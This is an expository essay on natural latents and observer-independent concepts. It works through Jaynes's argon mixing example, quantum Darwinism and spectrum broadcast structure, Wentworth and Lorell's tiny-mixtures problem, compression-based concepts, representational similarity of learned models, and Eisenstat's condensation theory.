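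Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon that nobody could tell apart until the discovery of a new substance, whifnium, that dissolves only one of them. Suppose Ann has two membranes, one that lets through only the argon on the left and one that lets through only the argon on the right, while Ben believes all argon is the same. Ann replaces the partition with the two membranes, placing the one for the left-hand gas on the left. The left-hand gas passes through that membrane and pushes the other one to the right, while the right-hand gas passes through the other membrane and pushes the first one to the left. Each gas doubles its volume and does about 1,730 joules of work, drawing heat from the surroundings.

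Ann gets about 3,460 joules of work in total, which equals the entropy increase she calculates times the temperature. Ben calculates no entropy increase, and he is right that he can't get any work from mixing the gases. But if he watches Ann, he sees a box of argon turn heat into work and finish with the same temperature, pressure and volume as before. This looks to him like a violation of the second law of thermodynamics.

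A Physics Forums discussion, *Gibbs paradox*, takes from Jaynes the lesson that we can't assign an entropy without choosing large-scale variables, so entropies depend on what our technology can distinguish. But once those variables are chosen, Ann and Ben can't choose the answers. If Ben used Ann's figure without having her membranes, he would expect 3,460 joules that he couldn't obtain.

Description lengths give the same energy. Before mixing, Ann can specify which kind each atom is by saying that one kind is on the left and the other on the right. After mixing, she would need about 1 bit per atom. At 300 kelvins, each bit the short description saves corresponds to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work, so 1.2 × 10²⁴ bits correspond to 3,460 joules. By Dennett's test, the separation of the two kinds was a real pattern even before anyone could detect it.

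Ann's variables also include Ben's. She counts the atoms of each kind, and adding her two numbers gives his total, but he can't work out her numbers from the total. They still agree about the quantities that both can measure, which is the only case Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers. Ben could even infer from the apparent violation that he was missing a variable. Biologists were in a similar position when they knew that something made the trees of one species alike but couldn't yet read DNA.

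### Relative to scale

Philosophers who use the idea of real patterns accept that the right description of a gas depends on scale. Ladyman gives Boyle's law as an example of a real pattern. At a fixed temperature, halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, but only approximately and only if the volume changes slowly. A few particles in a vast space don't behave like a gas. The gas laws use three variables to describe a system with around 10²³ and lose most of the detail, whereas descriptions of gliders in Conway's Game of Life can be exact.

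This doesn't mean observers can describe the gas however they like. Ladyman quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who called a body a particle if the distances between its parts don't matter for the purposes of an investigation, so even a planet can count as one. The investigator chooses the purpose, but the world determines whether the description works, and no purpose would make classical mechanics a good theory of electrons. Temperature also does well on Ladyman's test of whether something shows up in several independent kinds of measurement. It affects the pressure of a gas, the speed of sound in it and the rate of chemical reactions, while a glider appears only in the cells of its grid.

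In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) separates the objective and practical parts of this view more precisely. He considers a small box of fluid containing about 10²⁴ atoms. At the smallest relevant scale, a full description consists of 6 × 10²⁴ numbers for the atoms' positions and velocities. At a larger scale, the fluid is described by a few smooth functions that give the density, pressure and temperature at each point, and the Navier–Stokes equation describes how it flows.

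Physicists can derive that equation from the behaviour of the atoms, given some assumptions about their initial state. A small part of the information about the atoms therefore approximately follows laws of its own. Wallace says that there is "nothing pragmatic about this claim", because it is a mathematical fact about the theory of atoms. Practical considerations enter when we describe the result in ordinary language. We can treat either density or the mass of each region as basic and calculate the other from it, and the equations give no reason to prefer one choice. Natural latents can be labelled in different ways too.

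Scale also includes the interval between observations. Suppose one end of a 10 cm box of still air is slightly warmer than the other. For states a few seconds apart, the natural latent includes a separate temperature for each region. After several minutes the differences have faded and a single temperature is enough. After a day, if the walls aren't insulated, the air is at room temperature and its original temperature no longer matters. The observer chooses the interval, but the behaviour of the air determines which quantities persist over it.

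### Choosing the coarse-graining

A more sweeping objection is that observers choose even the large-scale variables of a gas. To calculate its entropy, physicists traditionally group the possible positions and velocities into small cells, a step called coarse-graining, and count the cells compatible with the large-scale state. Nothing in classical mechanics determines the size of the cells, so observers could choose different sizes and get different entropies. If so, temperature would reflect human choices, and AI systems that used the concept might merely have learned those choices from us.

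Changing the size of the cells has less effect than this suggests. Each molecule has three coordinates for position and three for velocity, so making the cells half as wide in every direction adds 6 bits per molecule to the entropy, whether the gas is hot or cold, compressed or spread out. Temperature depends only on how much the entropy changes when the gas gains energy, so it stays the same. Choosing different variables can make a difference, as it did for Ann and Ben, but that choice depends on what each of them can detect and control.

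The objection also appeals to Liouville's theorem. If we follow the exact motion of every molecule, the probabilities of the exact states never become more spread out, so an entropy calculated from them stays constant. The entropy increases only when we switch to a less detailed description. This is correct, but the description doesn't have to use arbitrary cells. McGlynn (2025) credits Jaynes with treating both this problem and the Gibbs paradox consistently. In Jaynes's approach, an experimenter who keeps only the final large-scale measurements must allow for every exact state compatible with them. There are at least as many of these as there were possible starting states, so the entropy can't decrease. The energy of the gas doesn't depend on this argument. As Wentworth points out in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, energy is conserved even in parts of the universe that no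 human will ever see.

Another argument is that temperature corresponds to no single property of matter. In a gas, it measures the average kinetic energy of molecules, but radiation also has a temperature and contains no molecules. This is not a problem for the redundancy test, which requires separate calculations of the temperature to agree but allows them to use different properties. For example, we could calculate the temperature of a hot oven from the speeds of the air molecules or from the spectrum of the radiation, and the results should match. Similarly, some textbook derivations work only for particles that barely interact, which excludes liquids, but distant parts of a glass of water still share a temperature.

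The hardest part of the objection concerns the initial state. If we exactly reversed the velocity of every atom in a box of gases that had mixed, the gases would separate again, and nobody could have predicted this from the temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth's account therefore assumes that the gas didn't start in one of these very rare states. Many physicists and philosophers explain why we never observe such states by assuming that the early universe had extremely low entropy. That assumption doesn't follow from the laws governing the molecules, so those laws alone don't make temperature a good summary. But if the assumption is true, it is true for every observer, whatever their sensors and goals.

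## Redundant records in quantum physics

Collisions in a gas soon destroy almost everything we could learn about its past except the conserved quantities, but light can carry detailed information much further. Zurek (2009), in *Quantum Darwinism*, points out that air molecules also pick up information about the objects they hit, but then scatter off one another until nobody could decipher it. Photons, the particles of light, hardly affect one another, so two people who receive different photons from a tree can still agree about where it is.

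The theory of quantum Darwinism explains agreement between observers by redundant records. This agreement needs explaining because measuring a quantum system generally changes it, so a second observer might only find what the first one's measurement caused. In *Objective properties from subjective quantum states* (2004), Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek called a property objective if many observers can access it at once, discover it without prior knowledge, and reach a consensus about it without prior agreement. They argued that this is possible because observers usually measure a small part of the object's environment, such as the light it has scattered, rather than the object itself, and so leave the object undisturbed.

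### One qubit and a hundred copies

The simplest model uses qubits. A qubit is a quantum system with two states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. It can also be in a superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, and a measurement then gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Suppose 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the qubit interacts with 100 environment qubits that all start as |0⟩. The interaction flips every environment qubit if the system is |1⟩ and none if it is |0⟩. The joint state is then

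a|0⟩|00...0⟩ + b|1⟩|11...1⟩.

Each environment qubit now has a copy of the system's value, 0 or 1, but not of the superposition, because quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown state.

The information that the system S shares with a fragment F of the environment is H_S + H_F − H_SF, as for ordinary variables, but with quantum entropies a whole can have less entropy than its parts. The joint state given above is completely specified, so the 101 qubits together have zero entropy, while the system alone has 1 bit. Any fragment also has 1 bit, as does the system together with any incomplete fragment. A fragment of 1 to 99 qubits therefore shares 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit with the system, which is all the classical information about whether the system is 0 or 1. The whole environment shares 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits. The second bit is about how the two halves of the superposition are related, and only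 a joint measurement of all the qubits can reveal it.

On a graph of shared information against fragment size, the line jumps to 1 bit at the first qubit, stays flat, and jumps to 2 bits at the hundredth. Real copies are usually imperfect. Suppose the two states of an environment qubit that stand for 0 and 1 have an overlap of 0.9, on a scale from 0 (a measurement can always tell them apart) to 1 (they are identical). The overlap for m qubits together is 0.9^m, so larger fragments hold clearer records. The table gives the shared information in bits for perfect copies, for these imperfect copies, and for a typical random state of the 101 qubits.

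| Qubits in the fragment | Perfect copies | Imperfect copies | Random state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 90 | 1 | 1.09 | 2 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With imperfect copies, the line rises steeply, levels off at 1 bit and rises again only near the end. Physicists call the flat part the plateau. Extra qubits there only confirm what an observer already knows. The redundancy number is R = N/m, where N is the number of environment qubits and m is the smallest number of them that supplies nearly all the classical information. If "nearly all" means 90%, R is 100 for the perfect copies and 10 for the imperfect ones. The random state has no plateau, because a fragment reveals almost nothing until it includes about half of the environment. Its information is synergistic, as in the secret-sharing codes.

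### One property with many copies

An observer who could measure the entire environment could learn about almost any property of the system, including properties incompatible with its being 0 or 1, but far fewer properties can have redundant records. Ollivier and colleagues calculated which ones can for a system surrounded by 50 environment qubits, describing each property by its angle from the copied one. With a 90% threshold, only properties within 0.23 radians (about 13 degrees) of the copied one can have redundant records. A stronger or longer interaction changes the number of copies but has little effect on which property they describe.

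Ollivier and colleagues also proved that the redundant information is unique. Suppose observers can infer two properties from separate fragments. Measuring one fragment doesn't disturb the other, so the two properties must be compatible, and together they form a more detailed property that also has redundant records. Combining all such properties gives a single most detailed one. The outline of the proof covers perfect records, and they say the result extends to nearly perfect ones in the usual models.

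The same step works for classical latents. If each observable determines both Λ and Λ′, it determines the pair, so there is always a largest redundant latent. In both cases the result may be trivial, because the largest redundant latent can be a constant, and a system that doesn't correlate properly with its environment leaves no redundant record.

### Spectrum broadcast structure

A plateau may not be enough for objectivity. Horodecki, Korbicz and Horodecki (2013), in *Quantum Origins Of Objectivity*, describe a pair of qubits that share the amount of information expected on the plateau but are still entangled, meaning that they have correlations no classical record could have. They admit that the example isn't conclusive, because it has only one fragment. They propose a stricter condition on the joint state of the system and the observed fragments, which they call spectrum broadcast structure:

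ρ = Σ pᵢ |i⟩⟨i| ⊗ ρᵢ(E1) ⊗ ... ⊗ ρᵢ(En).

Here the system has the value i with probability pᵢ, and ρᵢ(Ek) is the state of fragment k when the value is i. The product form means that the fragments are uncorrelated once we know i. The condition also requires each fragment's states for different values of i to be perfectly distinguishable.

This closely resembles the definition of a natural latent. The comparison in the table is mine, since Horodecki and colleagues wrote long before Wentworth and Lorell's paper.

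| Spectrum broadcast structure | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| The system's value i | The latent Λ |
| The observed fragments E1, ..., En | The observables X1, ..., Xn |
| Strong independence: given i, the fragments are uncorrelated | Mediation |
| Each fragment alone distinguishes all values of i | Exact redundancy, H(Λ\|Xk) = 0 |
| Suitable measurements leave the joint state unchanged | No counterpart, since reading a classical variable doesn't change it |

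If a state has this structure and each observer makes a measurement that distinguishes the values of i, then i is an exact natural latent over their results. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose observers measure whether each of the 101 qubits with perfect copies is 0 or 1. All the results match, so they have an exact natural latent, but the joint state is entangled and so lacks the structure. If we leave out any one environment qubit, the remaining 100 have the structure. A natural latent describes the results of one set of measurements, while spectrum broadcast structure describes the state and so constrains the results of every possible measurement.

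With imperfect copies, the match is only approximate. The best measurement of ten of the imperfect qubits identifies the system's value 97% of the time and leaves 0.20 bits of uncertainty about it. The records are still independent given the value, so mediation remains exact.

*Strong Quantum Darwinism and Strong Independence is equivalent to Spectrum Broadcast Structure* (2018) argues that the condition is stricter than objectivity requires, because observers can agree about a system even if their fragments share other information. For example, photons from a flickering lamp might all carry information about both the lamp's brightness and the tree's position. Redundancy is enough for observers to agree on the position, but mediation would also require the latent to include the brightness.

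Horodecki and colleagues apply their condition to a small sphere that could be in either of two places. The light falling on it has a wavelength much longer than the distance between the two places, so a single photon reveals almost nothing about where the sphere is. They therefore divide the photons into large groups, one for each observer. If each group contains a share m of the photons, the overlap between its two possible states after time t is about e^(−mt/τ), where τ is the time the light takes to destroy the superposition. With 100 groups, the overlap is below 0.0001 after 1,000τ. They concede that this grouping "may seem artificial and arbitrary", but reply that eyes and other detectors need a minimum amount of light and that the exact size of the groups doesn't matter. Rain likewise became a good natural latent only when we grouped the sensors.

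### How common such agreement is

In *Generic emergence of classical features in quantum Darwinism*, Brandão, Piani and Horodecki (2013) examine whether these results depend on carefully chosen interactions. They divide objectivity into two parts. Objectivity of observables means that all observers can learn about only one particular measurement of the system. Objectivity of outcomes means that the observers have nearly full information about the result of that measurement and agree on it.

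They prove that the first part holds for almost any interaction. Take a system with d perfectly distinguishable states that starts out uncorrelated with n other systems, and let them all interact in any way. Compare what happens to each of the n parts with a simpler process, in which someone measures the original system and prepares a state for the part that depends only on the result. For all but a fraction δ of the parts, the difference between the two processes is at most

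[27 ln 2 × d⁶ log₂ d / (nδ³)]^(1/3),

and the measurement is the same for all of them. For one qubit, 10¹⁵ parts and δ = 1%, the bound is about 0.01. Even the best test would then identify which process had occurred only 50.3% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%.

The bound is weak for small environments and large systems. The difference can never exceed 2, so for a single qubit and δ = 10% the theorem gives no information until the environment has about 150,000 parts. For ten qubits, even 10¹⁵ parts are too few. Brandão and colleagues leave open how to extend the result to systems with infinitely many states, which include any particle free to move through space.

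Objectivity of outcomes does not arise from interactions in general. After a random interaction, observers with access to less than half of the environment learn almost nothing about the system, so they have no result to agree about. Brandão and colleagues conclude that objectivity of outcomes must come from the special kinds of interaction found in nature. But if several observers each have nearly full information, they will agree with high probability.

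*Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* (Zhu, Salice and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental version of the qubit model. One qubit was the system, four were its environment, and another four disturbed the environment by an adjustable amount. With the disturbance off, a single environment qubit shared about 1 bit of information with the system, and adding a second or third made no difference. All four together shared about 1.83 bits, compared with an ideal value of 2. The plateau at 1 bit also remained under a weak disturbance.

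A larger circuit had two system qubits and ten environment qubits, with randomly chosen interactions. An observer could tell which of two states the system was in by adding up the results from several environment qubits, counting each as +1 or −1, and checking the sign of the total, much as a majority of moisture sensors would indicate whether it rained. These results confirm what quantum mechanics predicts for a device that makes copies. But Zhu and colleagues programmed the device to make them and chose in advance which qubits were the system, so the experiment can't show how common such copying is in nature.

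### Agreement, robustness and compression

The philosopher William Wimsatt defended an older form of the idea in 1981 under the name "robustness". He held that something is real if several independent means can detect it, and he warned that means may only seem independent if they share a hidden assumption. Many observers who all rely on light do not fully meet this standard. Several people on a hot road can photograph what looks like a pool of water where there is none. The light carries redundant information about how the hot air bends it. To rule out the pool, they need a different means of detection, such as walking to the spot.

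Agreement between observers has no direct counterpart in compression. If 100 observers each read one of the perfect copies, listing their results separately takes 100 bits, while a joint code needs 1 bit plus a short statement that all the results are the same. This saving shows that the records overlap, but only someone who has collected the records can calculate the saving.

A saving from compression also doesn't guarantee that any two observers know the same thing. Two random bits and their parity are compressible together, although no two of the three share any information. The invariance theorem compares observers who describe the same data in different languages, whereas the observers in quantum Darwinism have different data about the same object.

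### Who separates the system from its environment?

All of these results assume a division into a system and separate fragments, and a different division can remove the redundancy completely. Take the 101 qubits with perfect copies, and replace each environment qubit with a new one that is 0 if the old one matches the system and 1 if it doesn't. Every environment qubit matches, so in the new division the joint state is

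(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)|00...0⟩.

No fragment now shares any information with the system, although the physical state hasn't changed. Ben's list of matches caused a milder version of this problem for the coin.

Kastner (2014), in *'Einselection' of Pointer Observables*, argues that the theory is circular. Her target is the view that the whole universe always follows the ordinary quantum laws, with no collapse when someone makes a measurement. Calculations on this view show superpositions disappearing because the calculations assume that the environment consists of separate parts in random, uncorrelated states. She says that nothing in the laws justifies this assumption. She compares it with Ludwig Boltzmann's H-theorem, which derived the increase of entropy from reversible laws by assuming that molecules are uncorrelated before they collide. Her *Comment on "Quantum Darwinism, Decoherence, and the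 Randomness of Quantum Jumps"* (2014) adds that people base the division into parts on what they can identify and measure, such as distinct atoms, so the theory assumes the observer's classical world from the start.

Zurek rejected the comparison in a reply in Physics Today (2015). Boltzmann described an isolated classical system, where probability reflected only an observer's ignorance of its exact state. In the qubit model, the system has 1 bit of entropy even for someone who knows the joint state exactly. This difference weakens the analogy but doesn't explain where the division comes from.

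Another reply is that the laws of physics determine which property the environment copies. Kastner quotes the physicist Maximilian Schlosshauer, who notes that interactions depend on only a few quantities, such as position and charge, and that these are the ones we find to have definite values. She accepts that this may remove the observer from the choice of property, but objects that it still doesn't explain why the environment starts out independent of the system.

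Ollivier and colleagues had already conceded that the division of the environment into parts is "a priori arbitrary", and appealed to locality. Forces act locally, and observers in different places have access to different regions. Locality is a good reason to reject the division into matches, because checking whether a distant qubit matches the system requires access to both. Wentworth similarly appealed to locality in the classical case.

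Locality assumes that space already exists, so some physicists have tried to start with less. Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, look for the most useful division given only the set of possible states, the initial state and the Hamiltonian, which is the mathematical rule for how states change. If this works, physicists don't have to assume a division. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, argues that it can't work because any structure built only from the state and the Hamiltonian either contradicts observation or fails to describe it unambiguously. He was responding to a 2025 counterexample by Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio. He objects that they obtain a unique division by fixing certain numbers in advance, and that by the same logic one could claim to derive the masses of particles by writing them down.

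Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes an agreed division. I think quantum Darwinism is most convincing when read the same way, as explaining why observers in different places agree, given an agreed division. On this reading it isn't circular, but it can't show that the division itself is independent of observers.

Observers of a quantum system need to agree in advance only on where the fragments are, while Wentworth and Lorell's agents must also share probabilities. The quantum observers can choose among many incompatible measurements of each fragment, but the redundancy of the records determines which property of the system they can all discover.

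## Two agents whose predictions almost agree

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that both agents assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables, which agents who learned from different data never do. Their earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), shows that nearly equal predictions can lead to very different natural latents. In its example, two agents' predictions differ by 50 bits and their latents differ by a million bits.

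### A working channel or a broken one

Suppose someone sends a string of a million binary digits, X1, through a communication channel, and a string X2 comes out. Ann and Ben are about to see both strings. If the channel works, X2 is a copy of X1. If it is broken, X2 is random and independent of X1. In both cases, each string on its own looks like a million fair coin tosses. Ann is almost sure that the channel works, and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to its being broken. Ben is almost sure that it is broken, and gives the same probability to its working.

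Ann can use X1 as her latent. It mediates exactly, and X2 leaves only about a billionth of a bit of it unknown on average, because there is a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that X2 leaves a million bits unknown. Ben can use a constant, which is perfectly redundant and leaves about a billionth of a bit of shared information unexplained. Both latents are natural by any reasonable tolerance. But Ben's latent has no entropy, so Ann can't recover from it any of the million bits of entropy in hers.

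The usual measure of the distance between two sets of predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits we need to encode data with a code designed for the wrong probabilities. If the strings match, Ben's code is 50 bits longer than Ann's because he gave them a probability 2⁵⁰ times lower than she did, and if they don't match, her code is 50 bits longer than his. The divergence is therefore about 50 bits in both directions, while the strings take one or two million bits to state.

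Longer strings make the mismatch worse. With strings of N bits and doubts of 2⁻ᴹ, the divergence is about M bits, the latents differ by N bits, and their errors are about N/2ᴹ. Raising M from 50 to 100 only doubles the divergence, but it allows strings of 10²¹ bits with errors no larger than before. So no bound proportional to the divergence can limit how much the latents differ.

One might object that Ann and Ben don't almost agree. Each is nearly certain of what the other thinks nearly impossible, and a single pair of strings would show who was right. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a small divergence may be the wrong definition of closeness, but they are reluctant to give it up because they hope to connect the theory to thermodynamics. One commenter suggested comparing agents by which actions are best according to their models, and doubted that two AI systems with slightly different training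 data would differ in the way Ann and Ben do.

Another objection is that a little evidence sometimes should change our concepts. If neuroscientists have two rival theories of the brain and a new experiment decides between them, reading the paper's abstract may be enough to change how they describe everything else. This is a good defence of one person's change of mind, but it doesn't help two people who need to translate each other's concepts before the evidence arrives.

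Noise in the observations causes a much smaller problem. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) considers two people who see the same random bit, except that 1% of the time one of them sees an unrelated random bit instead. No informative variable is then certain to have the same value for both, but they still share 0.955 bits of information. The post calls this essentially the same problem as tiny mixtures. I think noise is milder, because the bit is still a good approximate natural latent, whereas with tiny mixtures, allowing approximation gave Ann and Ben very different latents. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) finds a similarly small error for two correlated, normally distributed measurements. Once either measurement is known, the other adds less than half a bit of information about the best latent that mediates exactly.

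### Finding out which case holds

More data can lead Ann and Ben to the same latent. Suppose they read both strings one digit at a time. If the channel works, each match doubles the odds Ben gives to a working channel. After 50 matches he thinks the two cases are equally likely, and after 100 he is as confident as Ann was at the start. If the channel is broken, Ann changes her mind sooner, because a single mismatch rules out a perfect copy, and the first mismatch comes, on average, at the second digit. By the hundredth digit, they almost certainly have the same latent for the remaining 999,900. This works only if both can observe the same system for long enough, so it can't help with a kind of event that neither has seen.

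After exactly 50 matches, neither of the original latents is any use to Ben, because a constant leaves about 500,000 bits of shared information unexplained and X2 leaves about 500,000 bits of X1 unknown. A commenter suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each case and a probability that each case holds, as people do with incompatible theories. We can combine these into a single latent that equals the shared string if the two strings match and is blank if they don't. The table gives this latent's errors, in bits, for Ann and Ben before they see any digits. The redundancy error shown for each agent is the larger of the two.

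| Latent | Ann: mediation | Ann: redundancy | Ben: mediation | Ben: redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1,000,000 | 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| The string X1 | 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| The shared string, or a blank | 0 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The combined latent works for both Ann and Ben, because its redundancy error is at most 1 bit whatever probabilities someone gives to the two cases. Ann still expects its value to be a million digits and Ben still expects a blank, but they can now state that disagreement in shared terms. The redundancy test doesn't require Ben to use this latent, since a constant also passes, and few learners would keep a variable they expect to be blank in all but one case in a quadrillion.

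Wentworth and Lorell found another latent that varies less between the agents. An agent draws a new X1 from its probabilities for X1 given X2, draws a new X2 from its probabilities for X2 given X1, and uses the two new strings as the latent. Ann's new strings are almost always copies of the originals, while Ben's are almost always noise. Yet the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent would imply about the originals. In an addendum of July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell proved a similar result for the general case. For n observables, the agents' rules for drawing the new values diverge by at most n times as much as their predictions do. They call this bound "mediocre" because it grows with n, though n can often be small.

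A stricter approach requires agreement after conditioning on whether the channel works. Ann and Ben make identical predictions whether they both assume that it works or both assume that it is broken, so we can require a latent to be natural in each case separately. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) shows why an average over the cases is not enough. A latent's redundancy error in one case can be as large as its average error divided by the probability of that case. For Ann's latent, this limit is a billionth of a bit divided by 2⁻⁵⁰, or about a million bits, and the error is that large if the channel is broken.

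The post proposes requiring the latent to stay natural however we weight the cases. This is sufficient, because we could put all the weight on any single case. The post also claims that it is enough for the errors to have zero slope as the weights change, but if this means the slope at one set of weights, the claim is false. Suppose two bits always match in one case and always differ in the other, and the cases are equally likely. Averaged over the cases, the bits are independent, so a constant latent has no error. The slope is also zero at these weights, and changing them to 51% and 49% adds only 0.0003 bits of error. But in either case alone, a constant latent has a full bit of error.

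A commenter illustrated the stronger requirement with pictures of red cars and red apples. If 99% of the pictures show cars, an approximate latent for the collection may be little more than the concept of a car. A latent that must work for every mixture of cars and apples can keep only what the two have in common, such as their colour.

### Code lengths hardly change

The compression test handles Ann and Ben's disagreement much better. Suppose an agent gives probability w to some hypothesis. The agent's probability for any data x is then at least w times the probability P₀[x] that the hypothesis gives it, so the agent's code length satisfies

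L(x) ≤ −log₂ P₀[x] + log₂(1/w).

Someone certain that the channel works needs 1,000,000 bits for a matching pair. Ben gave a working channel a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so he needs 1,000,050. A plain listing takes 2,000,000 bits, so both Ann and Ben find a real pattern, and their code lengths differ by 0.005%. For a pair that doesn't match, Ann needs 2,000,050 bits and Ben needs 2,000,000, so neither finds a pattern. Their code lengths differ by at most 50 bits for any pair of strings.

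If Ben had given the working channel zero probability, he would have needed 2,000,000 bits even for a matching pair. A Solomonoff prior avoids this by giving a nonzero probability to every hypothesis that a program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. Like Kolmogorov complexity, it depends on the coding language, but as Neth notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), different Solomonoff priors converge as the data grow.

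Some of this stability comes from asking about a pair of strings that already exists. Before seeing the strings, Ann expects to need about 1,000,000 bits and Ben about 2,000,000, so they disagree about compressibility as much as about latents. This suggests defining natural latents for particular data as well.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces entropies with Kolmogorov complexities. To mediate, a string Λ must form a nearly shortest description of all the data when combined with a separate remainder for each item. To be redundant, Λ must form a nearly shortest description of each item when combined with just one remainder. If two strings each meet both conditions, a short program can compute either from the other. The program's length grows with the approximation errors and with the logarithm of the data's complexity.

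For a matching pair, Ann and Ben can both use the shared string, and the difference between their codes adds only about 50 bits to the errors. This avoids the tiny-mixtures problem, but only once both have the same data. According to a review of the post, the post lacks rigorous examples of these latents. Two copies of a random string are an easy example, but showing that such latents exist in real data is much harder.

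### The same length with different parts

Two agents can also compress data equally well without sharing any concepts. For example, a dataset might contain four lists of a million numbers each. The first two lists are random whole numbers from 0 to 6. The third contains their sums and the fourth their differences, both reduced to the remainder after dividing by 7. Any two of the lists determine the other two. Listing all four directly takes 11.2 million bits. Ann's program stores the two original lists and calculates the sums and differences. Ben's stores the sums and differences and calculates the originals. Both programs are about 5.6 million bits long, and their lengths differ by at most a few dozen bits.

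Yet neither list in Ann's program gives any information about either list in Ben's. Ann can calculate Ben's lists by using both of hers together, but no single part of his program corresponds to a part of hers. The four lists have no natural latent, for the same reason that two random bits and their parity have none. The compression test doesn't measure how the programs work inside, so it gives both nearly the same score.

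*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* makes this point about the theory of shortest descriptions in general. A customer might classify drinks by colour and a bartender by alcohol content. If we know only that both have short descriptions of the drinks they have seen, we can't tell whether the customer will get what they expect when they point at a glass and ask for "one of those".

### Comparing learned models

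*Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents natural latents as a way to relate the concepts inside a neural network to those of a person, although in principle there might be no faithful mapping between them. Such a mapping would be easier to establish if it were enough for the network and the person to make similar predictions.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a class of models that includes many language models and image classifiers. These models turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and score each possible label by comparing the embedding with a list of numbers for that label. If two models make exactly the same predictions and use all the dimensions of their embeddings, a linear formula converts one model's embeddings into the other's.

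Two models can make nearly identical predictions and still have very different embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that give the same label the highest probability for every input but arrange the labels differently. As they increased the size of the numbers for the labels, both models came to assign almost all the probability to that top label. The divergence between the models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear similarity of their embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1, never rose above 0.001. The remaining differences in their predictions were in labels that both models gave extremely low probabilities, which barely affect the divergence.

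An average score shows even less, because models that make different mistakes can have the same average loss. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice and got average losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but a similarity of only 0.55. One model placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. Their predictions weren't similar either, with a divergence of about 1.1, nearly as large as the losses.

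Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues later proved, in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), that a stricter measure does give a guarantee. It compares the models' scores for every label, however unlikely. If these scores are close enough, the embeddings must be nearly linear transformations of each other. A small divergence gives a similar guarantee only if every label's probability stays at or above some minimum τ. The squared distance between the scores is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can't have a τ above 1/50,000, so this multiplier is at least 23 million.

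Nielsen and colleagues also trained small models to imitate larger ones. Small models trained to minimise divergence could match the larger model's predictions but lose concepts that a simple linear test could detect in the larger model's embeddings. Training small models to match the larger model's scores preserved the concepts better.

Comparing models in unusual circumstances can reveal differences that barely affect their average predictions. Suppose a third person, Cal, is completely certain that the channel is broken. If it is, Ben's and Cal's code lengths differ by only about 10⁻¹⁵ bits, too little for any realistic test on ordinary data to detect. But if we show all three 100 matching digits, Ben and Ann both expect the remaining digits to match, while Cal still expects coin tosses. Ben's model contains the idea of a copy and Cal's doesn't, although Ben's average predictions are far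 closer to Cal's than to Ann's.

Two models can agree in every circumstance and still have different parts, just as Ann's and Ben's programs for the four lists have different parts but reproduce exactly the same data. Such agreement would meet the theorem's requirement of identical predictions, but the theorem guarantees translation only for natural latents, and the four lists have none.

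## Condensation, a theory that scores concepts by description length

Ann's and Ben's programs for the four lists have almost the same length, so we can't choose between them by total length alone. Sam Eisenstat's paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) instead counts the number of bits someone has to read to answer a question. It starts from coding, as the compression test does, but ends with a theorem about when two agents must share concepts, much as the theory of natural latents does.

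Claude Shannon asked how to record a whole dataset in as few bits as possible. The best codes mix the data together, so a reader usually has to decode the whole file to find one fact. In *Condensation*, a review of Eisenstat's paper, Demski (2025) gives the example of a woman who keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder. Shannon's methods would make the diary as short as possible but wouldn't help her look up a particular visit.

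Demski explains the new problem with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks find the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with one or more questions, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The only thing to minimize is the amount of text the clerk fetches. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics each explain differential equations, a clerk has to fetch the same explanation twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Moving the explanation to a separate notebook with both tags avoids this.

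### The conditioned score

In the mathematical version, the answers are the observables X1, ..., Xn and the notebooks are latents. A latent variable model has one latent Λ_S for each non-empty set S of observables, where S corresponds to the notebook's tags. With three observables there are seven latents. Λ₁₂₃ contributes to all three observables, Λ₁₂ to the first two, and Λ₁ only to X1. Many of the latents can be constants, but those that contribute to an observable must together determine it.

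To answer questions about a set Q of observables, we read every latent that contributes to at least one of them. Adding up the entropies of these latents gives what Eisenstat calls the simple score. But anyone who reads Λ₁₂ also reads Λ₁₂₃, so the code for Λ₁₂ can leave out whatever Λ₁₂₃ already implies. The conditioned score allows for this:

χ(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S | every Λ_T whose set T contains all of S and more),

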